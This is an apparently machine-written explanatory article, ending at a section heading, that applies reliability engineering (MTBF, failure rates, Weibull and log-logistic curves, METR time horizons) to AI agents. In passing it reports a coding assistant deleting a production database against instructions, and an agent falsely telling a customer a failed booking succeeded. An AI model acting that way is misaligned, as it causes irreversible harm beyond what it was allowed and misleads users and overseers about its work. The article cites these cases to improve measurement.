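# Reliability engineering for AI agents: mean time between failures, bathtub curves, reliability growth and accelerated testing

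## What reliability engineers measure and how an AI agent fits the scheme

Reliability engineering studies how often products fail and what a maker can promise about it. Its central quantity, reliability, is the probability that an item performs its required function for a stated period under stated conditions. A car battery with a reliability of 95% over three years in Norway may have a much lower one over five years, or over three years in Arizona, and engineers must define what the battery has to do before they can give any figure. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by taking one action after another.

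*Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, treats quality in the ordinary industrial sense as the share of units that meet their specification on the first day of use. Reliability concerns how many still meet it after a week, a month or a year.

### The basic quantities

For a large batch of identical items that all start work at time zero, the reliability function $R(t)$ is the fraction still working at time $t$. It starts at 1 and never rises. The failure rate $h(t)$, also called the hazard rate, is the rate at which items that have lasted until $t$ fail in the next instant.

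$$h(t) = -\frac{1}{R(t)}\,\frac{dR(t)}{dt}, \qquad R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

Integrating the left-hand formula gives the right-hand one, so the failure rate at every age determines the chance of surviving to any age. In practice, engineers estimate the rate month by month. If 1,000 items survive to the start of their 13th month and 5 of them fail during it, the failure rate is 5 / (1,000 × 720 hours), or about 7 per million hours.

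For many mechanical and electronic products, a plot of these monthly estimates is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and drops over the first weeks or months, as units with manufacturing defects fail and leave the population. This is the early failure period, or infant mortality. The rate then stays flat during the intrinsic failure period, which covers most of the product's useful life, and climbs again in the wear-out period as materials degrade. Whether agents follow any such curve must be tested rather than assumed.

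Single-number summaries are more common than curves. For items that nobody repairs, such as light bulbs, engineers quote the mean time to failure (MTTF), which equals the area under $R(t)$. For items that are repaired, they quote the mean time between failures (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average length of a repair. Availability is the share of time the item is in working order, and over a long period it equals MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

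Suppose 50 office routers run for 2,000 hours each and fail 20 times between them. Together they have run for 100,000 hours, so the MTBF is 5,000 hours. If the failure rate is constant, it is 1/5,000 = 0.0002 per hour, and $R(t) = e^{-0.0002t}$. A router then has an 87% chance of running for 30 days without a failure, but only a 37% chance of running for 5,000 hours, the MTBF, without one. If repairs take 10 hours on average, availability is 5,000/5,010, or 99.8%.

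According to NIST, "failure rate" properly applies only to the first failures of items that are not repaired. For a system that goes back into service, the correct term is "rate of occurrence of failures". The distinction also applies to agents, because a single run ends for good while the service that launches the runs continues.

### From vacuum tubes to software

An early use of the idea came soon after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine aircraft by accidents per hour of flight, as Høyland and Rausand (1994) recount in *A brief history of reliability*. The discipline grew out of military electronics. Saleh and Marais (2006), in *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering*, name the unreliable vacuum tube as the catalyst and give a founding role to a 1957 report by AGREE, a Pentagon advisory group on electronic equipment.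 Part of the problem was the number of parts in a system. The mathematician Robert Lusser had worked out for German missiles during the Second World War that if a system needs all its parts, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs, so 100 parts at 99% each give a system at 37%. Contractors later predicted failure rates from a standard military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, whose method came to assume a constant rate for each type of component. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, argue that the MTBF figures this practice still produces mislead both customers and designers. According to another Pentagon handbook, MIL-HDBK-338B, software reliability became a discipline in the mid-1970s.

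Software fits the scheme awkwardly because it does not physically wear out. A program that worked last year will work this year as long as its inputs, hardware and interfaces stay the same. Its failures come from faults present from the start, which some input eventually triggers. Every copy contains the same faults, so testing a thousand copies on the same inputs gives no more information than testing one, whereas testing a thousand light bulbs gives much more. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) adds that conventional software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs produce the same result each time. Its failures look random because of the stream of inputs it receives, and one program can have quite different reliabilities under different patterns of use. Engineers describe each pattern with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of work the system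 receives and the share of each.

### What an agent is

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model. The scaffold sends the model a task, a list of tools (such as web search or database queries) and the history of the work so far. The model replies with a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. Each such cycle is a step. A run is one execution, which ends when the model issues a command to finish or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. The context window, the text the model can process at once, has a fixed size, so in a long run the scaffold may have to shorten or drop part of the history.

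As with other software, two copies of an agent with the same configuration have the same faults. But agents are usually not deterministic, because the model draws its output partly at random. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but at only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. The two figures would be equal if each task always had the same outcome, and the second would be about 2% if every run had an independent 61% chance of success. The agent fell between these extremes, succeeding or failing consistently on some tasks and unpredictably on others.

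### Choosing the unit, the exposure, the failure and the repair

The formulas above apply to an agent only after someone has defined the system being measured, the unit of operating time, what counts as a failure, and who or what makes repairs.

The unit can be one run. A run ends and is not put back into service, so the MTTF is the natural average. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach, counting time in steps and recording the step at which each agent first made a "claim", which ended its run. A run that reached step 20 without a claim is censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. Because steps are discrete, the failure rate becomes the probability $h_i$ of the event at step $i$, given that it has not happened before, and the probability of getting through $n$ steps without the event is $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$.

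The unit can also be a deployed configuration, meaning one model with its scaffold, prompts, tools and settings, in service at one organisation. This is a repairable system, so MTBF and availability apply to it. The unit can also be the model itself, across everyone who uses it, but that is too coarse for most purposes because the scaffold alters the result. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models with two scaffolds and found that the scaffold with an added memory for notes lowered every model's scores on long tasks or, at best, left them unchanged.

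Exposure is the amount of operation over which the analyst counts failures. It need not be measured in hours; the handbook that NAVSEA hosts uses "life units", which can be distance, rounds fired or attempts to operate. For agents, exposure can be measured in steps, runs, hours of operation or the time a skilled person would need for the same task. The ratios between these units vary by task. In the benchmark of Khanal and colleagues, document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25. Two agents, one doing each kind of task, could therefore have equal failure rates per human hour but differ about threefold in failures per step.

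According to NIST, the engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure. This seldom causes disagreement with a pump, but it is less clear for an agent that finishes eight subtasks out of ten. On tasks that take a person two hours or more, the ten models fully completed a little over half of the tasks, but 59% of the work when partial completion earned credit. Failures also differ in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database against instructions. A failure count that gives this the same weight as a formatting error is of little use to anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent.

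Some failures begin outside the agent. In a trial of 1,368 runs, Khanal and colleagues lost 46 because free usage quotas ran out. They excluded these from the results, although they also argue that dependable infrastructure is part of an agent's reliability. A reasonable test comes from military practice, which excludes a failure if its cause does not exist in the operational environment. By that test, a failure should be counted if it comes from a quota that real customers will also reach.

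Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for a profile of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they keep separate from the success rate. *New Paper*, their announcement of the work, describes this as the difference between the nature of failures and their rate. A router manufacturer uses the word for something closer to what Rabanser and colleagues call accuracy.

Repairing an agent can mean restoring service or changing its configuration. Staff can restore service by restarting a run, reversing a wrong action or finishing the job by hand, but the fault remains. A restarted run may still succeed because the model draws a different output, much as an intermittent hardware failure clears without any remedy. Developers can change the configuration by rewriting a prompt, correcting a tool or replacing the model. This may remove faults or introduce new ones, and data from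 before the change then describe a different product. MTTR measures the time taken to restore service, while reliability growth models deal with the effect of successive changes.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In a 30-day month it receives 10,000 requests. Each starts a three-minute run of 8 steps, for a total of 80,000 steps and 500 hours of operation. The outcome is wrong in 400 runs. In 40 of these, the agent pays the wrong person or the wrong amount. In the other 360, no money moves, and an automatic second run would correct 240 of them. Twice in the month, the payment tool changes its reply format, and staff take the whole service offline for three hours to adapt it.

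| Unit | Exposure | What counts as a failure | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Requests | Any wrong outcome | None | One failure per 25 requests |
| Run | Steps | Any wrong outcome | None | One per 200 steps |
| Run | Hours of operation | Any wrong outcome | None | One per 1.25 hours |
| Request, with one rerun | Requests | Wrong outcome that remains after the rerun | Automatic rerun | One per 62.5 requests |
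| Run | Requests | Wrong payment | None | One per 250 requests |
| Deployed configuration | Hours in service | Service offline | Staff adapt the tool connection | One per 357 hours; availability 99.2% |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same month's data, so a vendor could advertise an MTBF of 357 hours for an agent that gets a refund wrong every 75 minutes of operation.

Failures and operating hours must be counted for the same unit, whether that is the shop or the model. Suppose 20 shops use the same model, and once in a 720-hour month a faulty update by its provider stops all 20 together. Counting by shop gives 20 failures in 14,400 shop-hours, and counting by model gives one failure in 720 hours, so both give 720 hours between failures. Adding up the hours of all the shops but counting the update as one failure gives 14,400 hours, which is too high by a factor of 20. Even in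 the correct count by shop, the 20 failures amount to only one independent observation because they share a cause.

The "stated conditions" in the definition matter just as much. Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of ordinary requests wrong and 22% of disputed ones. If one request in ten is disputed, the overall error rate is 4%, as in the example. If a delivery problem raises the share of disputes to one in five, the error rate rises to 6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

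### Progress through a run and months in service

A router has one age. An agent has two, and the failure rate can depend on either.

An agent's age, measured as progress through a run, starts from zero with each new task. The failure rate can change during the run because the history in the context window keeps growing and early mistakes stay in it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines what repeated runs and step-by-step outcomes can establish about this kind of aging.

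Months in service are counted from the day a configuration goes live. The model's parameters do not decay in that time, but its environment changes as the shop revises its refund rules, a supplier changes a tool, and customers learn which phrasing gets a refund approved. Ordinary software becomes obsolete in a similar way as the interfaces around it change. If an agent keeps notes between runs, the age of a run and the months in service are somewhat harder to separate, because a new run inherits part of the old ones.

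Analysts who record only one of the two ages can mistake one for the other. At a constant 0.5% chance of failure per step, a refund run of 8 steps fails about 4% of the time. If requests become more complicated over six months and the typical run grows to 16 steps, nearly 8% of runs fail. A monthly chart of failures per run would show what looks like wear-out, even though the failure rate per step is unchanged.

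## Estimating a mean time between failures from an agent's runs

The simplest way to estimate an agent's MTBF is to treat its failure rate as constant, regardless of age, and divide hours by failures. It is harder to decide which hours and failures to count, and to work out which promises about reliability the result can support.

### From a test log to an estimate

The team writes down what will count as a failure before anyone looks at the runs. An agent's work is full of borderline cases, such as a correct report that arrives late, and people who settle them after seeing the totals tend to do so in their own favour. The rule also has to cover runs that the test program cuts short. Khanal and colleagues, for example, ended a run once it had used 120,000 input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) or once the agent had made the same tool call three times within six steps. As with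 usage quotas, hitting such a limit is a failure if the deployed agent will work under it too. If the limits exist only to save money during testing, the analyst treats the run as censored. This slightly overstates reliability, since an agent that reaches a limit is often already in trouble.

The exposure is the total running time of all the runs, including those that succeeded or were stopped early. Suppose a company tries out an agent in 100 runs. The agent finished the job correctly in 86 of them, which took 340 hours in total. Eight runs failed after a total of 30 hours. The other six had also run for a total of 30 hours when the trial ended and the company stopped them. The exposure is therefore 400 hours, and dividing it by the 8 failures gives an estimated MTBF of 50 hours.

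The successful and interrupted runs belong in the total because they are evidence of operation without failure. An analyst who averaged only the eight failed runs would get 30/8, or less than four hours. The formula follows from the constant rate. If the rate is $\lambda$, a run that lasts $t$ hours without failing has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and a run that fails at hour $t$ has probability density $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these together for all runs, with $r$ failures in $T$ hours, gives

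$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{r} e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{r}{T}, \qquad \widehat{\text{MTBF}} = \frac{T}{r}$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the rate that makes the observed data most probable. How the hours divide among the runs makes no difference.

Lost runs distort an estimate most when they are not lost at random. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, free usage quotas covered the short tasks but ran out before the long ones, which inflated the apparent success rates by up to 15%.

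Eight failures are few, so the estimate needs an interval. For a test that stops after a set amount of exposure, the standard 90% interval uses the chi-square distribution:

$$\frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.95}(2r+2)} \;\le\; \text{MTBF} \;\le\; \frac{2T}{\chi^2_{0.05}(2r)}$$

Here $\chi^2_{0.95}(n)$ is the value below which a chi-square variable with $n$ degrees of freedom falls 95% of the time. With $T = 400$ and $r = 8$, the two values are 28.87 and 7.96, and the interval runs from 28 to 100 hours. A 400-hour trial would produce 8 or fewer failures only 5% of the time if the true MTBF were 28 hours, and 8 or more only 5% of the time if it were 100 hours. A trial four times as long, with 32 failures in 1,600 hours, would give the same 50-hour estimate but narrow the interval to 37 to 69 hours. A trial with no failures gives only a lower limit on the MTBF.

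Buyers usually care whether an agent will finish a job of a certain length. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with an MTBF of 50 hours completes an 8-hour job with probability $e^{-8/50}$, or 85%. The ends of the MTBF interval give 75% and 92%. The agent completes a 50-hour job, which is as long as the MTBF, only 37% of the time, as with the routers.

The interval also depends on the failures being independent, and testers of agents often break this condition by running the same task several times. If an agent can never do a task, its repeated failures on that task are really one finding. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, normally runs an agent six times on each of its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third,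 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the eight failures in the example came from two tasks that each failed four times. The estimate would still be 50 hours, but the trial would contain only two independent events, so the interval would widen to roughly 16 to 280 hours. A practical way to account for this is to resample whole tasks. The analyst draws tasks at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the MTBF. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the results serves as the interval.

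### The half-life model

Most public evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, in which a program checks the finished work and records whether it passed, but not when a failed run went wrong. If the failure rate is constant, an agent that passes a share $p$ of tasks of length $t$ has a failure rate of $-\ln(p)/t$. If 92 of 100 four-hour tasks pass, the MTTF is 48 hours, close to the 50 given by dividing total task hours by the number of failures. If only half pass, the formula gives 5.8 hours and the division gives 8, because the division counts all four hours of each failed run as working time.

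METR reports this halfway point as an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the agent succeeds at it half the time. To measure it, METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

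Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. The time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \text{MTTF} = \frac{T_{50}}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T_{50}, \qquad \frac{T_q}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

where $T_q$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of it, and the 99% horizon is 1/69. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten.

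Ord's reasoning resembles Lusser's rule for missiles, with the subtasks of a long task in place of the missile's parts. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also implies that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

The evidence for the half-life model was fairly loose. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and found that they fitted better than METR's own curves for some agents and worse for others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, whereas the half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error and asked for a formal comparison.

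A horizon measured in human hours gives an MTTF in human hours, not in the agent's running time. METR notes that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent works five times faster, an MTTF of 23 human hours is less than five hours of running time.

The human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. These attempts resemble censored runs because they show that a task takes at least some people longer than the time they spent on it.

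### How much rests on the constant rate

Ord soon gave up the constant rate as the default. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), credits Hamilton (2026), who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution:

$$p(t) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The scale $\eta$ stretches or compresses the curve in time, and the shape $k$ determines whether the failure rate falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). Hamilton found values of $k$ below 1 for every model. This doesn't establish that the rate falls during a run, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Either way, the shape changes every conversion from a horizon. Ord puts the typical value of $k$ at about 0.6. With that shape, the mean is 2.8 times the median, compared with 1.44 times for a constant rate, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160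 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69.

METR fits a different curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian write it with base-2 logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{\ln 2}$$

This is the survival curve of a log-logistic distribution. It falls like $t^{-b}$ for long tasks, so when $b$ is 1 or less, the area under the curve, which is the MTTF, is infinite. This may be the case for agents, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.87.

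Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at $b = 1$, the boundary between a finite and an infinite MTTF. On METR's curve, $b$ equals 1 when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the boundary is therefore an 80% horizon of 14.75 minutes, and METR's rounded estimate was 15. An unrounded estimate of 15.5 minutes would give an MTTF of about 27 hours, while 14.6 minutes would give an infinite MTTF.

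To compare the three curves, consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers its tasks able to measure reliably. METR added this warning in May 2026 with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve. All times below are in human working time.

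| Curve | Mean time to failure | Mean failure-free time within the first 16 hours | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 23 hours | 11.5 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 44 hours | 10.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Log-logistic, $b = 0.87$ | Infinite | 10.8 hours | 3.2 hours | 76 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

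All three agents would have the same headline score, but a buyer who needs 99% reliability could trust them with a 15-minute job, a five-minute job or hardly any job, depending on which curve the analyst chose.

Further fitting to the existing data won't settle the choice between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. Hamilton compared both on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. A pooled analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies, and separate outside that range. Their 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of about six. Ord, working from Hamilton's fits, reports a wider gap, with the Weibull 99% horizon 1/20 as long as the log-logistic one. Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

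The shape is also uncertain. Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and at 0.9 the 99% horizon would be 1/110 of the 50% horizon. The estimates are somewhat uncertain even at moderate success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and finds any increase from 0 to 50% hard to rule out.

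Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes two minutes. Two of the 16-hour agent's three 99% horizons in the table fall in this range, where a task's human time does little to predict whether the agent will complete it.

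Measuring high reliability directly would avoid the extrapolation, but it takes many tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR declines to publish 99% horizons partly because they require so many tasks, and partly because the tasks would have to be very short and a few broken ones could distort the result. If mistakes in the instructions make 1% of the tasks in a test impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%.

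The table's third column gives the area under each curve up to 16 hours, which survival analysts call the restricted mean. The three values lie within 10% of each other, although the full means range from 23 hours to infinity. Most of a full mean comes from jobs longer than anyone has tested. A supplier who has tested jobs of up to 16 hours can defend a restricted mean, but needs evidence that the failure rate is constant to defend a full MTTF.

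### Different work, different rates

Even a well-measured rate belongs to the work that produced it. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. They divided the tasks evenly among three kinds of work and four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human time, with 33 tasks in each combination. Every task consisted of three to six weighted subtasks, so an agent could earn partial credit. In a task to repair a slow database query, for example, finding the cause earned 25% and a working fix another 35%. The average scores with the simpler of the two scaffolds were:

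| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half as tasks grew longer, while document scores barely moved. These scores measure partial credit, not probability of survival, so they convert only roughly into failure rates. If document work failed at a constant rate per minute, a score of 0.71 at two hours would imply about 0.99 at five minutes, but the models scored 0.74. Document processing went wrong about as often in short jobs as in long ones, so failures per job would describe it better than failures per hour. An MTBF in hours would make the agent look good on long documents and poor on short ones only because of the unit.

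The unit also affects one of the study's main claims, that success declines faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues treated tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long and predicted 33% success, but the model achieved only 22%. In human time, however, those tasks are at least six times as long as a five-minute task. Using a factor of six lowers the prediction to 19%, slightly below the model's actual result. Analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same runs, depending on whether they measure task length in tool calls or human minutes.

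An agent therefore has a separate failure rate for each kind of work, and its combined MTBF depends on the operational profile, meaning how its time is split among them. The combined MTBF is found by averaging the rates, weighted by time, and inverting the result. If an agent fails once in 10 hours of software work and once in 100 hours of document work, and spends half its time on each, its overall rate is $0.5/10 + 0.5/100 = 0.055$ failures per hour. Its combined MTBF is about 18 hours, whereas averaging the two MTBFs directly would give 55. Newer models would score higher than these ten, but METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

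### Claimed rates and rates in service

Makers of disk drives have long advertised MTTFs of a million hours or more. A million hours is 114 years, so no manufacturer has watched a typical drive last that long. Manufacturers instead run many drives for a much shorter time and assume a constant failure rate. An MTTF of a million hours implies that about 0.88% of drives fail each year. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, compared such claims with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at large computing sites. Annual replacement rates of 2–4% were common, and some systems reached 13%.

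Part of the gap comes from different definitions of failure. Customers replace a drive when it causes trouble, but the manufacturer may test that drive and find nothing wrong. Operating conditions also matter because heat and workload in a machine room differ from those in a test laboratory.

Agent developers could easily repeat this history. A thousand half-hour runs with five failures make 500 hours of exposure and an MTBF of 100 hours, although no run lasted longer than 30 minutes. The figure doesn't measure how the agent behaves on the third day of a job, with a long history in its context window. METR similarly regards 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A supplier can guard against the misreading by stating the length of the trial's longest run next to the MTBF.

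There are signs of a gap between benchmarks and daily use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal research work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. A gap in this direction is still plausible, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

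### Errors that the agent repairs itself

Another objection is that agents do not have gaps between failures at all. The blog post *MTBF Is Dead When Your Agent Self-Heals* describes an unnamed team whose dashboards showed 98% of requests succeeding and 0.3% of tool calls failing, but which was spending four times as much on tokens as planned. When the team counted the attempts inside each request, it found that successful requests typically took 2.7 tool calls instead of the intended one. The agent was failing and trying again until something worked, which the success rate did not show. On this view, a failure count includes only the failures an agent does not recover from, so the system may have been getting worse for weeks by the time its MTBF drops.

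The anecdote is unverifiable but easy to believe. Its lesson, though, is to count two kinds of event. Computer memory has corrected its own bit errors for decades, and engineers log corrected and uncorrectable errors separately. An agent's developers can do the same with recovered errors (failed tool calls, rejected outputs, retries) and user-visible failures. The two rates are connected:

$$\text{MTBF}_{\text{visible}} = \frac{\text{mean time between errors}}{1 - c}$$

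where $c$ is the share of errors from which the agent recovers. Suppose the log of the 400-hour trial contains 120 recovered errors besides the 8 visible failures. An error then occurs every 3.1 hours, $c$ is 94%, and the visible MTBF is again 50 hours.

Counting recovered errors gives the early warning sought in the blog post. In a normal 50-hour week, this agent makes about 16 errors, and one reaches a user. If a tool deteriorates and errors double while $c$ stays the same, two will reach users, and nobody would notice the change. But a rise from 16 errors to 32 is very unlikely to be chance. The blog post recommends tracking the cost of recovery for each success and the distribution of recovery attempts. Both measures can be reported alongside an MTBF but don't replace it.

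It also objects that agents' failures are correlated. An agent that misunderstands a tool's input format, for example, will make the same mistake on every retry. The objection is correct, but total hours divided by failures is still the average time between failures in that trial. Correlation makes the interval too narrow and predictions for other conditions less trustworthy, as with the tasks that failed four times each.

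An agent may also appear to have recovered from a failure when it has not. If a booking tool fails and the agent tells the customer that the booking went through, a log of responses records a success. The blog post therefore recommends checking the actual outcome after the run, such as whether the booking exists or the email reached the right address. These checks take more work than reading the agent's final message, but without them the visible MTBF will be too high.

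Severe failures should be counted separately. Suppose that in seven of the eight visible failures the agent gave up and a member of staff finished the job, at a cost of $20 each, and in the eighth the agent paid $5,000 to the wrong account. The estimated MTBF for severe failures is then 400 hours, with a 90% interval from 84 to about 7,800 hours, which is so wide because the estimate rests on one event. That event accounts for 97% of the trial's losses, which come to $12.85 per hour of operation. If the trial had missed it, the company would have recorded an MTBF of 57 hours, only slightly better than 50, and losses of 35 cents an hour.

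## Checking for early failures and wear-out within a run

Few products follow the bathtub curve, the most familiar picture in reliability engineering. In a 1978 Pentagon report on maintenance, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap found the complete shape in only about 4% of aircraft items, a figure that came from United Airlines. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) lists that figure alongside a Swedish study from 1973 and a US Navy study from 1982, which each found the shape in 3% of items.

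Equipment more often showed part of the bathtub curve than all of it. According to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, most of the equipment in these studies had a high early failure rate, and about 90% had no identifiable wear-out period. Most of the Navy's equipment, by contrast, had no early failures, which the article attributes to thorough testing and running-in before service. Its equipment also wore out more often, with 20% having a wear-out period, partly because of corrosion at sea. The shape of the curve thus depends on how an owner screens and uses a product as well as on how the maker built it.

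Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, question even the left side of the curve, arguing that a real product's failure rate is unlikely to fall from time zero. They urge care with burn-in, the practice of running new products in the factory until the weak ones fail.

Operators need to know whether an agent's risk of failing at the next step rises or falls during a run. If most failures come early, a check soon after the start will catch them before much work is wasted. If the risk rises, operators should split long jobs into shorter ones.

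### How mixing tasks makes the rate fall

In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan explained why the failure rate of aircraft air-conditioning units seemed to fall with age. The units on any one aircraft failed at a constant rate, but that rate differed between aircraft, so the decline appeared only when the records were pooled.

Tasks can mix in the same way. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with 1.0 per hour. Among the runs still going after $t$ hours, the failure rate is

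$$h(t) = \frac{0.1\,e^{-0.1t} + 1.0\,e^{-t}}{e^{-0.1t} + e^{-t}}$$

The pooled failure rate starts at 0.55 per hour, the average of the two rates, then drops to 0.36 after one hour and about 0.16 after three. By then 74% of the easy runs are still going but only 5% of the hard ones, so 94% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Because no task's failure rate has changed, an agent that lasts past the first hour probably just had an easy task, and the falling pooled rate doesn't show that agents settle into their work.

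Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, attributes the falling pooled failure rate of any mixture of units with constant rates to the growing share of strong units among the survivors. The slope of the pooled rate at any moment equals minus the variance of the survivors' individual rates, so the pooled rate falls as long as those rates differ.

Mixing units with different failure rates can even hide wear-out. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) worked through a population in which 70% of the units had a rising failure rate (a Weibull shape of 1.5) and 30% had a low constant one. The pooled rate began to fall while 51% of the units that wear out were still working. Gurland and Sethuraman warn against the common habit of pooling data from different sources to get a larger sample.

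### The falling rates in METR's results

In January 2026, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to results from METR's benchmark and found shapes below 1: 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the tasks. The benchmark pools very different kinds of tasks, which affects how to read these shapes. Under a Weibull curve with shape $k$, the failure rate is proportional to $t^{k-1}$. Taken at face value, a shape of 0.6 means that an agent ten hours into a task fails at 40% of its rate after one hour. For a person, with a shape of 0.37, the figure is 23%.

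Hamilton found the shapes encouraging because agents seemed to become less likely to fail as they worked, though more slowly than people do. Larger models failed less at every stage, but the shapes showed no link with model size. Developers might therefore have to train agents specifically to make fewer errors the longer they work. Hamilton also warned that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data, which makes it hard to tell what the time axis measures.

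Ord dropped the half-life model less than two weeks later because every AI model's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Puzzlingly, Claude Opus 4.5 had a fitted shape like that of the other models, even though its excellent 50% horizon and only average 80% horizon should have given it an unusually low, more human shape. Ord suspected noise in the small amount of data available for any single model.

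The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted the same mix of easy and hard tasks, which would push all their shape parameters below 1. The lower human figure might likewise mean that people and their tasks varied more, rather than that people improve as they work. The time axis also distorts the result. Between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty nearly flat, extra minutes add few failures, so a survival curve will show a falling failure rate even if the agent's risk per step is constant.

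### What a second run adds

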